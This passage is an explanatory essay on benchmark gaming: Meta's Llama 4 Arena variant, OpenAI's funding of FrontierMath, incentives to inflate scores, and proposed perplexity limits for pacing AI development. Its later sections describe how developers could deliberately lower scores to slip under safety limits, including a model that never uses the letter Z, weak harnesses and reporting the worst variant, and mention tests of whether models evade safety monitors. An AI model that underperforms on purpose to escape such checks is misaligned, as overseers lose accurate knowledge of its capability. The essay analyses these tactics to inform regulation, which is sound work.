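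Some people also suspected Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this and said users were seeing uneven quality because the software still needed adjusting. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

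Both men could be right, since a company can choose a different variant for each benchmark without training on any test questions. LeCun did not lead the Llama 4 team and had just left to start his own company, so his account is not neutral. But the gap between second place and 32nd supports it, at least for the Arena, because the gap is far too large to be luck by LMArena's own estimate. Voters evidently liked the experimental version much better, but its ranking was misleading because people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model.

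### Why abstaining looks bad

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a published score with this equation:

s = q + ξ + ε / B

Here q is the model's real quality, ξ is any predictable bias, including the effect of targeting the test, and ε is random error, which shrinks as the benchmark's validity B rises. When a company trains towards a benchmark, the benchmark-specific part of the gain, b, becomes part of ξ. The public, including buyers, investors and journalists, sees only s.

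Suppose two equally good models would each score 70 on a benchmark without targeting it, and targeting adds 8 points. If only one developer targets the benchmark, its model scores 78 and the other looks worse. If both do, the models still tie, at 78 instead of 70.

Developers still face pressure to target the test when buyers are sceptical. Suppose two models both have a true score of 70, and buyers subtract 8 points from every score because they assume that everyone targets the test. The developer that targeted it scores 78 and gets credit for 70, while the one that didn't gets credit for only 62. The second developer could announce that it hadn't targeted the test, but outsiders can't check this, and a competitor that had could falsely announce the same. Fine-tuning for one benchmark cost about $95 in the earlier example, which is too little to deter anyone.

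Scores also influence investors. The forum post *Measuring is not enough anymore* mentions a leading venture capital firm that presented a METR graph as the most solid basis for investing more in AI. The graph shows the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR made it to inform people about risks, but a company that does well on it can show its result to investors.

Better tests would reduce the reward for targeting, but Esposito and Zhang argue that private companies have too little reason to pay for them. A benchmark's maker captures only part of its value, because competitors, customers and governments also use the results. In their model, the maker stops investing once its share of the added value falls below the added cost, even though further investment would still benefit the public.

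The cost also grows as models improve. A question separates the best models only if its difficulty is close to their ability, and fewer experts can write such questions as that ability rises. Questions also become less useful as developers learn what to expect. These conclusions follow quite directly from Esposito and Zhang's assumptions about costs. Their data on experts' pay come from micro1, a platform that supplies such experts and would benefit if companies spent more on them.

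### Reasons for restraint

A business that plans to spend millions on a model can try it on its own work first. If the model scores well on public benchmarks but does badly in the trial, the developer loses the sale despite having paid to train for those benchmarks. Trials work best for large customers with tasks they can grade. A person choosing a chatbot subscription, or a journalist writing on release day, will rely much more on published scores.

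Developers also need accurate measurements for their own decisions. Patel (2026) describes building a language model as a long series of comparisons between datasets, training recipes and model designs, and says each comparison needs a forecast of how well the model will do on tasks the developer cares about. Research and development compute costs billions of dollars a year, so a laboratory that believed its own inflated scores could waste a great deal of money on the wrong data.

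That is a strong reason to keep good tests, but not to publish them. A laboratory can use private held-out tests to make decisions and still train towards the public benchmarks for its announcement. The need for accurate measurement therefore helps protect the laboratory from misjudging its own models but does little for outsiders.

Targeting benchmarks seems to hurt a company's reputation mainly when outsiders can detect it. Llama 4 damaged Meta's standing with developers because anyone could download the released model and compare it. Outsiders can't compare a closed model with the variants the company rejected, or find out which training data it bought to target a benchmark. Many companies also target benchmarks to some degree, so a company accused of it can reply that its competitors do the same.

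### Tests that developers own or pay for

Developers increasingly report results on benchmarks they made themselves. In the 2025 announcements, Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that the developer reporting the result had wholly or partly created. Ten were OpenAI's, and more than half of the 36 came out in 2025.

A company's own benchmark can be better than public ones, since the company knows what customers do with its models and can afford experts to write the questions. But its staff decide what counts as a correct answer and when to publish, and they have seen the questions throughout development. If the questions stay secret, outsiders can't rerun the test on another company's model. Publishing them solves that problem, but they can then end up in everyone's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

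FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a developer funds an outside organisation's benchmark. Epoch AI introduced this set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until that day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known.

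Epoch AI later explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had access to the problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI was holding back. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. No evidence has emerged that it broke this agreement, and it had good reason not to, since training on the problems would have ruined a test it had paid for.

A developer with access to a benchmark's problems can benefit without training on them. It can see which areas of mathematics they cover, try several harnesses, and choose the version of the model that does best. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems, so customers did not get the performance OpenAI had announced. The lower score doesn't show that the announced result was dishonest, because the released model was a different version, OpenAI had probably let its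 model compute for longer, and the two tests used different sets of problems.

The 50 withheld problems help detect only large score inflation. For a model that solves 25%, the score on 50 problems has a standard error of 6 points, so the score on the other 250 would have to be about 13 points higher for the difference to clearly exceed chance. A larger withheld set would work better, and disclosing the funding from the start would also help. Refusing money from AI companies would be harder, because few other buyers are willing to pay for problems this difficult.

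### When a low score is the goal

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify dangerous capabilities in advance, such as helping novices make biological weapons, and connect test results to decisions about development and release. A company that wants to release its model therefore has a reason to prefer low scores on these tests.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal perplexity measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued for using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. A week later, in November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

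Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The calculation starts from the loss, an average over N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

Perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower one. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit to limits, including a minimum perplexity, until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

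As a measure of progress, perplexity is harder to inflate than benchmark scores. Practising word problems in the style of GSM8K won't make a model much better at predicting a large and varied body of unseen text. But developers who wanted to look less capable could easily manipulate perplexity by making the model's predictions worse.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a highly capable model that a company could build to never use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite.

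A milder version would be enough to get around a limit. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each such token a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Each one then adds about 46 to the sum, which raises the average loss by about 0.046. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5's loss is only about 0.03 below GPT-4o's, though the units may differ.

An auditor would notice the missing letter but would probably miss some subtler tricks. A company might change how it divides text into tokens, train for something other than predicting the next token, or use data that happens to worsen the measurement. Larsen and colleagues think it could be unclear which of these count as cheating, and they want competent auditors to read the training code and data.

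In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve in an essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that it has drawbacks as a limit. One drawback is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect what a model gains at that stage. Faisal (2026) reports the figures behind this argument in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

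| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Claude Sonnet is a smaller example, as three versions from 3.5 to 3.7 had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pretraining has improved quickly again since then.

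Kaplan therefore expects a limit on loss to push laboratories towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic is also concerned that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods, which would produce a sudden jump once the limit was lifted.

Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to capability, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers have since got more of their gains from other methods, which the rules often don't count. They had commercial reasons to do this, so the shift isn't evidence that the rules caused it.

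Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

The estimate could be too low or too high. Companies under a limit would move people and compute into post-training, which would raise the 52%. But the capability scores come from benchmarks, and much of the targeting happens in post-training, so some of the measured progress at fixed perplexity may be benchmark-specific. Some of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 may also be benchmark-specific, though o3 was clearly better at mathematics and programming as well.

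Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on perplexity. They accept that post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, but they think an imperfect limit would slow development and that developers could improve the limit later. Pachocki had also acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and proposed combining it with other measures.

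According to Faisal, Kaplan would use three measures instead: a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the laboratories would check these measures. A capability score would catch o3, but it would also give developers a reason to make their models do badly on the benchmarks used to calculate it.

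Every method of raising a score can be reversed to lower it. A developer can filter benchmark-like data out of the training mixture, use a weak harness, allow one attempt instead of ten, or report the worst of 20 variants. In terms of ΔS = g + b, a company advertising a model wants b to be large and positive, while a company trying to stay under a limit wants b to be negative, so that the model's ability improves but its score doesn't. Even an unfamiliar answer format can hide much of a model's ability. The small Llama base model that scored 0.6% on MATH500 reached 40.5% after a little training.

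Equal preparation helps against this too. If an auditor fine-tunes every model on the relevant tasks before testing it, a developer gains little by leaving those tasks out of training. For perplexity, Larsen and colleagues suggest a similar extra round of training to bring out abilities a company has deliberately hidden. This training would require access to the model's weights, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

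Regulators could also apply the limit to the score that a company advertises, measured with the same harness. The company would then have to choose between looking capable to customers and safe to the regulator. This would not work for models kept for internal use, because the company does not need to impress customers with them. Anthropic's lowest published loss is for such a model.
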